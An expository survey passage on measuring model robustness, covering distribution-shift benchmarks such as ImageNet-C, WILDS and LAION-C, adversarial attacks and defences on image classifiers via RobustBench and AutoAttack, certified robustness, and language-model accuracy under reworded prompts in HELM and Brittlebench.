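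A training method can also give a model positive effective robustness while lowering its accuracy on both standard and shifted data. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the model's shifted accuracy with the method minus its shifted accuracy without it. If B were A trained with such a method, its relative robustness would be 72 − 75, or −3 points. A useful method should score above zero on both measures.

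Taori and colleagues applied the measures to 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. The models included 86 with some treatment meant to improve robustness and 30 trained on much more data than usual. On ImageNetV2 and similar collections of new images, most of the treatments gave little or no effective robustness. Extra training data helped slightly in several cases. At best, one model trained with 300 million additional images dropped 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. Another model trained on the same 300 million images did slightly worse than predicted.

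The results on video show why both measures are needed. In one test, models had to classify the hardest frame in a short stretch of nearly identical frames. On average, models trained on adversarial examples were 6.7 percentage points more accurate than predicted, but 8.5 points less accurate than comparable models without that training.

### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness assumes that ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how widely this holds, using more than 3,000 trained models and several kinds of shift. They plotted each model's ordinary accuracy against its shifted accuracy and measured how close the points lay to a straight line. R², the share of the variation the line accounts for, was 0.996 for ImageNetV2, 0.990 for CIFAR-10 (tiny images in ten classes) with added fog, and 0.984 for a set of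 satellite images from later years. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same lines as neural networks. Training for longer, or on more images of the same kind, moved models along the line but not above it.

The lines are straighter on a probit scale, which stretches the distances between accuracies near 0% and 100%. Recht and colleagues give a simple model of why this might be. Suppose each image has a difficulty, each classifier j has a skill s(j), and the probability of a right answer is Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the accuracy of classifier j is

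accuracy = Φ((s(j) − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Applying the inverse function Φ⁻¹ to both sides leaves an expression that is linear in s(j). The same is true for a second test set with a different μ and σ. One can then eliminate the skill, which gives

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + v

where u and v depend only on the two test sets. The predictions for models A and B came from such a line. With a variance of 1 in both test sets and a mean difficulty half a unit higher in the second, a model with 90% ordinary accuracy should get 82%, and a model with 80% should get 69%. The more accurate model loses 8 points and the less accurate one loses 11, although both face the same increase in difficulty. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that it is the true explanation.

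When accuracy on shifted data closely follows a linear trend with ordinary accuracy across models, a higher shifted accuracy usually reflects a higher ordinary accuracy, and calling the model "more robust" adds little. The trend is weaker for some shifts. Miller and colleagues found an R² of only 0.44 for CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise that changes each pixel independently. When they used noise with the same correlations between pixels as the images, R² rose to 0.93.

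The most serious exception is Camelyon17-WILDS, a dataset of small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, in which the model has to detect breast cancer that has spread to the tissue. Among models with 95% accuracy on the hospitals they had trained on, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%, so ordinary test scores would be almost no help to a hospital choosing between them.

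Models with higher ordinary accuracy can even do worse on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the right answer, can be enough to cause this. They also prove a lower bound on the shifted error of a linear classifier under such conditions. A tester therefore has to check several models on a new kind of shift before using ordinary accuracy to predict accuracy under that shift.

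### Scores for the worst group

Camelyon17 is one of ten datasets in *WILDS*, a benchmark by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020). They chose shifts that arise in real applications, with help from specialists in those fields. The inputs include photographs from wildlife cameras, online comments, molecules and computer code.

Koh and colleagues treat each dataset as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, cameras or regions. If P(d) is the distribution of data in domain d and q(d) is that domain's share, the whole distribution is the sum of q(d) × P(d) over all domains. A shift is a change in the shares between training and test. In domain generalization, the test domains have a share of zero in training. In Camelyon17, for example, the test images come from a hospital that contributed no training images. In a subpopulation shift, every test domain appears in the training data, but some are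 rare.

For subpopulation shifts, WILDS usually scores a model by its accuracy in its worst domain. In the FMoW-WILDS dataset, models identify land use in satellite images. Koh and colleagues give an example in which a model gets 55.3% right in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, so its score is 32.8%. If 90% of the test images came from the Americas and 10% from Africa, the average accuracy would be 53%, and the failure in Africa would hardly affect it.

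A worst-group score is stricter than an overall average, but it is still an average within each group. It also depends on how the tester draws the groups. If a model has acceptable accuracy across Africa but does badly in one country, a score by continent would not show it.

Across the ten WILDS datasets, standard training gave substantially lower accuracy on shifted data, and existing training methods for handling shifts did not close the gap. These results cannot show how often real shifts cause large drops, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets where the shift caused a large drop. They list others that they left out because performance barely fell, including one on object recognition by self-driving cars in different places and one on Yelp reviews by different users.

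### Training on the test's own corruptions

An average-case test is informative only if the model has not been trained on the changes it contains. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the 15 types of corruption in ImageNet-C, and to declare it if they did. They supplied four more types for development, including speckle noise and spatters of rain or mud on the lens. They also allowed training with other distortions, but nobody can say exactly how different these have to be from the 15 types. A developer might train on a type of noise that is not in the test but closely resembles one that is.

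Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, cite a 2021 study by Mintun, Kirillov and Xie which found that training methods meant to improve robustness worked well only because their distortions resembled those in ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues also measured how much training on a test's own distortions can raise a model's score. They redrew images as short vertical lines, and a large vision model got 51.2% of them right. After further training on other images with the vertical lines and the test's other distortions, it got 93.6% right, and its accuracy at the highest severity rose from 19% to 90%. Its accuracy on undistorted images hardly changed, from 99.8% to 99.2%, so the ordinary score did not reveal the extra training.

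Li and colleagues ran this experiment to show that the distorted images still contained enough information to classify them. They do not recommend training on such images as a way to make models robust. Training on a particular corruption can be sensible for a user who expects it, but the resulting score is little evidence of robustness to other corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one kind of blur did not carry over to other kinds.

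### A fixed list of changes

ImageNet-C gives equal weight to each of its 15 corruption types. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions drawn at the frequency at which they occur in practice, but nobody knows those frequencies for every use. Snow, for example, does not appear in a hospital's images but may be common in those from a camera on a mountain road. Either operator could reweight the results for its own use if the developer has published the error for each corruption type.

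It is harder to tell whether robustness to the changes in a test carries over to other changes. Taori and colleagues found that effective robustness on image corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial examples, the correlation was −0.05. Some individual corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted robustness to natural shifts better than the average over corruptions did, but models trained on those corruptions did not improve much on new collections of images. A good average over many artificial corruptions is therefore weak evidence of robustness to natural shifts, at least for the models of 2020.

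Testers can also build a test set from images that an existing model gets wrong, as was done for ImageNet-A with the errors of a ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues found that less accurate models scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, but among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. The images were hard mainly for models like the one used to choose them, so a sharp rise in scores on such a set can overstate how much models have improved.

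### Training data that already contain the shift

In 2019 a tester could assume that a model trained on ImageNet had seen few blurred or foggy pictures. Many current vision models train on huge collections of web images that include many of both. Li and colleagues searched one such collection, LAION-400M, and easily found images resembling each group of corruptions in ImageNet-C. A good ImageNet-C score may now mean that a model can handle unfamiliar images, or only that it was trained on similar ones.

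Extra training data also complicates effective robustness, which compares a model with others trained on the same ordinary data. In a mathematical model by Miller and colleagues, accuracies on ordinary and shifted data fall close to a line if the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers learned. Extra training data can contain information about the shift, which may lift a classifier above the line. In their tests, models for recognizing animals followed a different line if they had first trained on ImageNet, but models for satellite images stayed on the same one. A model that does better than the line predicts may therefore have done so because it had seen similar images.

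Li and colleagues made LAION-C to replace ImageNet-C, using six distortions too strange to be common on the web. One rebuilds the image as a mosaic of small tiles from other pictures. Others cover most of the object with geometric shapes or stickers, or overlay a checkerboard of light and dark squares. Each distortion has five levels of severity, and the model chooses among 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat or chair. Nineteen people did the same task in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each image.

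| Model or observer | ImageNet accuracy | LAION-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 89.8% | 67.5% |
| EVA-02-L | 90.1% | 66.8% |
| ViT-H, trained on LAION | 88.6% | 57.3% |
| Best human observer | – | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | – | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 50.2% |
| Average human observer | – | 47.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 19.9% |

The best specialized vision models did better than the best human. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead on distorted images. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general models from OpenAI and Google that accept images and text, scored between the average and the best human. Newer models have since replaced both, so these 2025 results do not show how the leading models of late 2026 would score.

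The overall averages hide large differences between distortions. On the checkerboard images, the best model in the published results got 98.6% right and the best human 63.4%. On the mosaics, the best human was ahead, with 58.0% against the best model's 53.6%. The models may also have succeeded for reasons that would not help on other images. At the highest severity, the stickers covered about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models guessed the class from what remained of the background. A model that recognizes boats by the water around them would probably do worse with a boat on a trailer.

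Accuracy on ImageNet poorly predicted some of the differences between models on LAION-C. Two versions of the same basic design scored 85.4% and 85.5% on ImageNet, but 36.4% and 47.1% on LAION-C. Models also ranked somewhat differently on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the same model scored higher on both tests in roughly five out of six pairs.

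Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that the distortions in LAION-C are less familiar to web-trained models than those in ImageNet-C. They found web images that resemble the ImageNet-C corruptions, and models scored lower on LAION-C. LAION-C was also further from LAION than ImageNet-C was on a standard measure of the distance between image collections (about 70 versus 40). The lower scores are the weakest evidence, because a test can be hard even when its images are familiar. The distance is more direct evidence, but it covers only LAION, and other companies may have trained their models on different images.

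Avoiding familiar images also makes a test less realistic. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose corruptions that cameras and weather produce, while few systems will have to recognize a dog in a mosaic of unrelated pictures. Li and colleagues accept this and treat their distortions as a stand-in for surprises that nobody can list in advance. It is an open question whether models that handle these distortions will also handle real surprises. Taori and colleagues found a weak link between robustness to artificial shifts and robustness to natural ones, which is a reason for doubt.

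## Tests of classifiers against deliberate attack

An attacker can often make an adversarial example by altering an image so slightly that a person would not notice. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, lists an ordinary neural network that classifies 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. When an attacker may shift each colour value by about 3% of its range, the network's accuracy falls to 0%. Averages can hide this weakness, so researchers use worst-case tests, in which an image passes only if no change within a stated limit makes the model misclassify it.

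### Threat models and robust accuracy

A worst-case test needs a threat model, which states what the attacker knows about the model and which changes the attacker may make. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the answers. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the leaderboard, assumes a white-box attacker. This is the more cautious assumption, because a white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack.

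The threat model also limits the size of the change. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. The most common limit, written ℓ∞ ("L-infinity"), caps the change to each number separately. With a limit of 8/255, the attacker may raise or lower every number by up to 8 steps. The ℓ2 limit instead caps the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, on a scale where each number runs from 0 to 1, the attacker could change one number by half its range, or all of them by about 2.3 steps out of 255.

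Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model gets right under every allowed change. If f(x) is the model's answer to image x, Δ is the set of allowed changes, and the test has n images x(i) with correct labels y(i), then

robust accuracy = (number of images for which f(x(i) + δ) = y(i) for every δ in Δ) / n

Leaving the image alone counts as an allowed change, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

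Croce and colleagues took their limits from earlier researchers, who had chosen them to be small enough that the correct label should stay the same. Robust accuracy depends heavily on the limit, so a score means little without it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, for one network design and training method, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47% at 8/255, 33% at 12/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255, which is barely better than guessing among ten classes.

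Robust accuracy is still an average over images, although each image is scored by its worst case. Croce and colleagues found that it varied widely between the classes of CIFAR-10, and that many models did especially badly on deer.

### How an attack produces a score

Testers cannot try every allowed change to an image. With a limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, and the number of combinations has 3,780 digits. Some methods avoid trying them all, but Croce and colleagues note that calculating robustness exactly is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Testers therefore attack each image and count how many are still classified correctly.

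Most attacks reverse the logic of training. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. An attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to increase the loss. The best-known method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats one step many times:

next image = P(current image + step size × gradient of the loss)

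The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and P moves any number outside the limit back to the nearest allowed value. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so each number goes up or down by the same amount. The attack succeeds if the model misclassifies one of the resulting images.

A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image, but an attack can also fail because it missed an adversarial example that exists. The images on which it fails therefore include all those on which the model is robust, and perhaps others, so an attack can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy.

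### Defences that failed

This upper bound can be far too high, and a defence can raise it without making the model any harder to fool. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows how this happens with the loss that most PGD attacks use. When a model is extremely confident in its answer, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow. In one published CIFAR-10 model, almost every entry of the gradient was zero. When Croce and Hein divided the model's output scores by a constant, which doesn't change its answers, the same attack succeeded on many more images. Researchers call this kind of false protection gradient masking.

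Croce and Hein retested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers with a stronger set of attacks. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models. RobustBench lists four methods published in 2019 and 2020 that have clean accuracy between 89% and 94% but robust accuracy of 1.35% or less.

One defence had a robust accuracy of 52.4% according to its inventors, but the new attacks reduced this to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues then ran one of those attacks from 30 random starting points instead of one, which reduced it to 7.4%. The leaderboard also refers to an evaluation of the same defence on a different network, where an attack designed for the defence reduced robust accuracy to 0.16%.

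An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, and researchers had long known that they needed such attacks. In a 2019 checklist, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarizes, Carlini and colleagues ask for adaptive attacks, a varied set of attacks, and checks that each attack has run long enough. Croce and Hein found that researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could still get the evaluation wrong, and Croce and colleagues recount that Tramèr and colleagues broke several defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. Inventors who test their own defence also have little reason to keep searching for an attack that defeats it.

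### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein's answer was AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks with no settings for the user to choose. Two are improved versions of PGD, which begin with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. One of these replaces the usual loss with a ratio. If z stands for the model's output scores, this loss is

−(z for the right class − highest z for a wrong class) / (highest z − third-highest z)

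Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves the ratio unchanged, so high confidence does not protect a model from the attack. The third attack looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack that makes up to 5,000 random attempts on each image and needs no gradient. Each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier ones failed. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a "minimal test" for new defences, and did not claim that it finds every adversarial example.

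RobustBench applies AutoAttack to published models and ranks them. Because standard attacks are unreliable on some models, Croce and colleagues admit only those that have generally nonzero gradients, give the same answer each time they process the same image, and do not run an optimization procedure while classifying. They also add a warning if Square Attack, which does not use gradients, lowers a model's score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks. An attacker who can use the gradients should do at least as well as one who cannot, so this result suggests that the gradients are misleading.

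The leaderboard also records any stronger attacks that outsiders find, and these still matter for recent models' scores. One network scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but adversarial examples made for the network it was built on reduced this to 64.20%, below the underlying network's own 66.56%. MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after training by suppressing small variations in its internal signals, seemed to raise one leading model to 72.08% and another to 75.28%. Attacks adapted to it lowered these scores to 68.94% and 73.10%, each below the same network's score without MeanSparse. Once a fixed test becomes standard, a method can do well on it by being unusually hard for its particular attacks to defeat.

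### The leading scores

The table gives the highest robust accuracies on four versions of the test. The first two rows come from copies of the leaderboards stored in April 2026. The other rows come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July 2026 study of the models on RobustBench, and show results under AutoAttack alone.

| Images | Limit on the change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
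| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |

The last two figures may be a few points too high because both belong to models that use MeanSparse. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards, adapted attacks lowered the robust accuracy of every MeanSparse model in the ℓ∞ test by two to just over three points.

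These are the latest scores on the leaderboards, though Bunzel notes that the most recent model on RobustBench dates from 2024. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues presented the CIFAR-10 leader in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), where they call the problem "still unsolved". Like nearly all the best models, it relies on adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. An early network trained this way, from 2018, has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, so six years of work added about 30 points. Changes of 3% can still make the leading model misclassify over a quarter of the images, on a task where ordinary classifiers make almost no errors without an attack.

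Classifiers become more robust with larger models and more training data, but the gains are small relative to the increase in scale. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that using ten times more training data reduced the share of successful attacks by about 3.2% on average, while making the model ten times larger reduced it by about 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected data did better than others trained on much more data.

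### Certificates and proofs

Another way to assess robustness is to prove that no allowed change to a particular image can alter the model's answer. Such a proof is called a certificate. The share of test images that have a certificate and are classified correctly is a lower bound on robust accuracy, since the model may also be robust on images for which the method finds no proof.

Randomized smoothing provides certificates for ℓ2 changes, using a result that Cohen and colleagues published in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The method turns an existing classifier into a "smoothed" one. It makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and returns the answer that the original classifier gives most often. The noise on each number follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If p is the probability that the original classifier gives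 the leading answer on a noisy copy, the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 size below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The formula follows from a bound that *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) restates. A change of size d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and in the worst case it lowers the probability of the leading answer from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). The answer is safe while this stays above one half, which it does until d reaches σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

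For example, the radius R is 0.64 when σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9. If the tester also knows the probability q of the second most common answer, a formula in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) gives a larger radius, (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). When q = 0.05, this radius is 0.73.

Testers have to estimate p from a sample, so the certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the tester can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also makes the copies harder to classify, which tends to lower p. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, not the original.

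A certificate for one kind of limit may also be of little use for another. Changing each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a change with an ℓ∞ size of 8/255 but an ℓ2 size of 1.74. With σ = 0.5, the certificate would cover this change only if the original classifier gave the same answer on more than 99.97% of the noisy copies.

Many formal verifiers calculate the range of values that each part of the network can take when the input varies within the limit. If the right class always has the highest score, the verifier has proved that the model is robust on that image. The calculated ranges are often wider than the real ones, so a verifier may fail to prove robustness even when the model is robust. Exact methods avoid this problem, but Croce and colleagues wrote that these methods do not scale to large enough models.

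RobustBench includes a five-layer network from 2020 that was trained so that its robustness could be verified. Its provable robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a point. However, its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, less than half that of the leading model. Developers currently have to choose between a weak model whose robust accuracy is known almost exactly and a much stronger one for which only an upper bound is known.

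Verification tools have since been applied to other tasks. *NNV3* (2026), which describes one such tool, cites studies of networks that classify video, detect malware or process time series. An annual competition compares the tools on a common set of problems. Eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the next round as a comparison of scalability and speed, which suggests that network size is still a main obstacle. An international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, also deals with formal methods for assessing robustness.

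A proof of robustness also depends on its assumptions. Verifiers may assume exact arithmetic while the deployed program rounds its numbers, and *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) cites work on exploiting such rounding errors in verified networks.

### An interval for robust accuracy

An attack gives an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and a verifier gives a lower bound. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attack finds allowed changes that make it misclassify 300 of these, so robust accuracy is at most 60%. A verifier proves that the model classifies 450 images correctly under every allowed change, so robust accuracy is at least 45%. For the remaining 150 images, the attack failed but the verifier found no proof. If a stronger attack succeeded on 80 of them, the upper bound would fall to 52%, and if a better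 verifier certified another 50, the lower bound would rise to 50%.

This interval shows that the model meets an acceptance threshold of 40% and fails one of 65%. The evidence is insufficient for a threshold of 50%, although a paper that reported only the attack would give 60%, and the model would seem to pass. The interval is valid only if the attack and the proof concern the same model, images and limit on the change. It describes only these 1,000 images, and an estimate for new images of the same kind would add a margin of error of about three percentage points at each end.

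### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust models usually have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. Bunzel measured the difference for 186 models on RobustBench and found that it depends on which ordinary models are used for comparison. On ImageNet, the robust models were on average 17.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model, but 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary models with the same architecture. Across the four tests in the table, the average gap to ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture ranged from 3.5 points for CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 limit to 17.5 points for CIFAR-100.

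The comparison by architecture is the better estimate of how much accuracy is lost in making a model robust, because it does not count the effect of using a weaker network as an effect of adversarial training. However, for about half of the models, Bunzel had to use a related architecture because nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinary version. For ImageNet, Bunzel used ordinary networks trained with an older recipe, although a better one was available, so the true loss there may be greater than 8.5 points.

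Researchers disagree about whether making a model robust must reduce its accuracy on clean images. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues (2019) according to which the trade-off is inherent and not just a result of poor training. Suppose, as an invented example, that an image has one clear feature that indicates the right class 95% of the time, and many faint features that together indicate it 99% of the time but that an attacker can reverse. A model that uses the faint features is right 99% of the time on clean images and almost never under attack, while a model that ignores them is right 95% of the time on both. More training data would not remove the trade-off, because the faint features are both useful and easy to manipulate.

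Pang and colleagues (2022), by contrast, argued that robustness and accuracy "could be reconcilable" if robustness were defined properly. A definition can create a conflict if it allows changes large enough to turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog, because a model that classifies both pictures correctly then fails the robustness test. Hornischer's argument about the digits 2 and 7 relies on a similar problem. But this problem cannot easily explain the results on RobustBench, whose limits should leave the correct label unchanged. If people can classify these images correctly before and after every allowed change, then high accuracy and high robustness are compatible in principle, and the difficulty is finding a model that has both.

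The leaderboards suggest that part of the loss in clean accuracy is avoidable. Croce and colleagues found that extra training data reduces it. Combining models also helps. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, a system that mixes a robust network with an ordinary one has a clean accuracy of 83.08% and a robust accuracy of 41.80%. Compared with the leading model, it gains almost eight points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy. These results are consistent with Tsipras and colleagues, since a smaller trade-off could remain however good the methods become. But the gaps Bunzel measured reflect the methods of 2018 to 2024 and are not necessarily fixed.

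Whether a more robust model is worth its lower accuracy on unattacked inputs depends on how often attacks occur. In Bunzel's CIFAR-10 comparison, the best ordinary model classifies 99.5% of unattacked images correctly, against 93.68% for the most robust model. If attacks always defeat the ordinary model and the robust one remains 73.71% accurate under attack, the robust model makes fewer errors once attacks exceed about 7% of all inputs. That threshold is lower if errors under attack do more harm than ordinary ones, as when an attacker is trying to get a weapon past a scanner.

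### Small changes and real attackers

Many critics object that real attackers don't need to keep their changes small. An attacker can put a sticker on a road sign to make a camera misread it, or crop or rotate a banned picture to get it past a filter. People mostly attack language models by writing text. A score for tiny pixel changes may therefore be irrelevant to the attacks a system will face. Croce and colleagues accept much of this. They describe robustness to small changes as necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good result on their benchmark does not guarantee that a model is safe in use.

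Enlarging the set of allowed changes cannot raise robust accuracy, because the model must classify images correctly under both the old changes and the new ones. If a model classifies 60% of images correctly under tiny changes, it classifies at most 60% correctly against an attacker who can make those changes and also rotate the picture. An upper bound on robust accuracy under small changes therefore applies to any stronger attacker, but a certificate of robustness to small changes does not guarantee robustness to rotation. This argument assumes that the real attacker can make the small changes. A person with a sticker cannot control every pixel that a camera records, so a model that fails the pixel test might still withstand the sticker.

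Models that resist one kind of attack can be weak against others. *MultiRobustBench*, by Dai and colleagues, tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), worst-case accuracy across these attacks was below random guessing. Robust accuracy under one threat model is therefore weak evidence of robustness under others.

Tests that assume the attacker knows the whole model can be relevant even when a company keeps its parameters secret, because secrecy offers limited protection. Croce and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, so an attacker can practise on a public model. However, they also found that examples made for a robust network rarely fooled an ordinary one.

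Another reply is that research on small changes has uses outside security. In 2020, RobustBench's FAQ listed several, such as training models that adapt better to new tasks, are easier to interpret, or are robust to unfamiliar changes. Croce and colleagues also found that CIFAR-10 models with higher robust accuracy tended to be more accurate on corrupted and shifted images, but they note that these models often had higher clean accuracy too, which could explain the result. Taori and colleagues, who adjusted for clean accuracy, found almost no such link on ImageNet.

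## Tests of language models and agents

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so a program can mark its answers. A language model writes text in reply to input text, called a prompt. Two correct replies may have no sentence in common, and a correct reply may be unusable by a program that accepts only a single letter. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps using tools, such as a web browser or a customer database. It can complete a task in different ways, and may also take unauthorized actions while doing so.

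To calculate a score, a tester needs a way to grade the output and a definition of good performance. The grader may be a person, another language model, or a program that looks for an expected answer or checks the final state of a database. Good performance means a right answer when questions are reworded, the same result each time when runs are repeated, a refusal when a request is for harmful help, and a safely completed task when an agent reads data written by strangers.

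### Rewording the question

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a comparison of 30 models better known as HELM, measured robustness by a worst case for each item. The team altered questions in ways that kept their meaning and counted only the model's lowest score on any version of a question. If x(i) is a question, y(i) its right answer, T the set of changes and m the grader's score, then

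robust score = average over all i of the lowest m(answer to t(x(i)), y(i)) for any t in T

This measure has the same form as robust accuracy for image classifiers under attack, but the team tried only a few mild changes, whereas an attacker would search for a damaging one. The main set of changes put the text into lower case, shortened phrases such as "it is" to "it's", misspelled up to a tenth of the words, and replaced each space with one to three spaces. Because the team applied these changes together, it did not have to test each one separately. The team used the measure only for classification, question answering and document retrieval, because it is hard to say how the right answer to a long writing task should change when the prompt does.

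Some models' scores fell sharply when the text was altered. TNLG v2, which has 530 billion parameters, had the third-best score on questions about the plots of books and films, but that score fell from 72.6% to 38.9%. When OPT, which has 175 billion parameters, judged whether online comments were toxic, its accuracy fell from 51.3% to 8.8% on comments mentioning Black people and from 50.8% to 24.3% on comments mentioning White people.

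OPT's low robust scores are partly a result of its low accuracy, which was close to chance before anyone altered the comments. Guessing between two answers gives 50% on an ordinary test, but a worst-case score counts an item only if the model gets every version right. A model that guessed separately on each version would therefore score 25% with two versions and 12.5% with three.

### What an average can hide

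Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each in five wordings, and its accuracy is 90% for each wording. The share of questions it gets right in all five wordings depends on whether its errors fall on the same questions.

| Pattern of errors | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst wording | Right in all five wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same ten questions are wrong in every wording | 90% | 90% | 90% |
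| Errors are independent | 90% | 90% | 59% |
| No question is wrong in more than one wording | 90% | 90% | 50% |

With independent errors, the share is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The three models have the same average accuracy and the same accuracy on the worst wording, so only the item-by-item score distinguishes them. That score, however, depends on how many wordings the tester tries. With ten wordings at 90% each, the model with independent errors would get 35%, and a model whose errors never overlapped would get 0%. Item-by-item scores from two benchmarks are therefore comparable only if both use the same number and kinds of changes.

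Researchers now report several of these figures. *The Wording Effect* (2026), for example, presents BenchDrift, a method that gives the originally reported accuracy along with the worst and best accuracy over all the rewordings that passed a check of their meaning. The range shows how much the published score depended on one choice of words.

### Results on newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tests two commercial models and six with public parameters on altered questions from eight well-known benchmarks. Word-level changes include typos, extra spaces and deleted words. Padding puts characters such as quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, and added context might be a persona or an emotional phrase. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases of the questions. The table shows, for five of the models, how many percentage points accuracy fell under the most damaging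 change in each group, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Greater scale does not seem to remove the problem. Word-level changes lowered the commercial models' scores about as much as the other models' scores, although padding lowered them far less. GPT-5 might have done better with more time to reason, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. Claude Opus 4.5 made fewer errors overall when it reasoned step by step before answering, but word-level changes still lowered its score by 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without that reasoning.

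Two changes together can also lower accuracy much more than either change alone. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, some pairs lowered the accuracy of a small Qwen model by up to about 45%.

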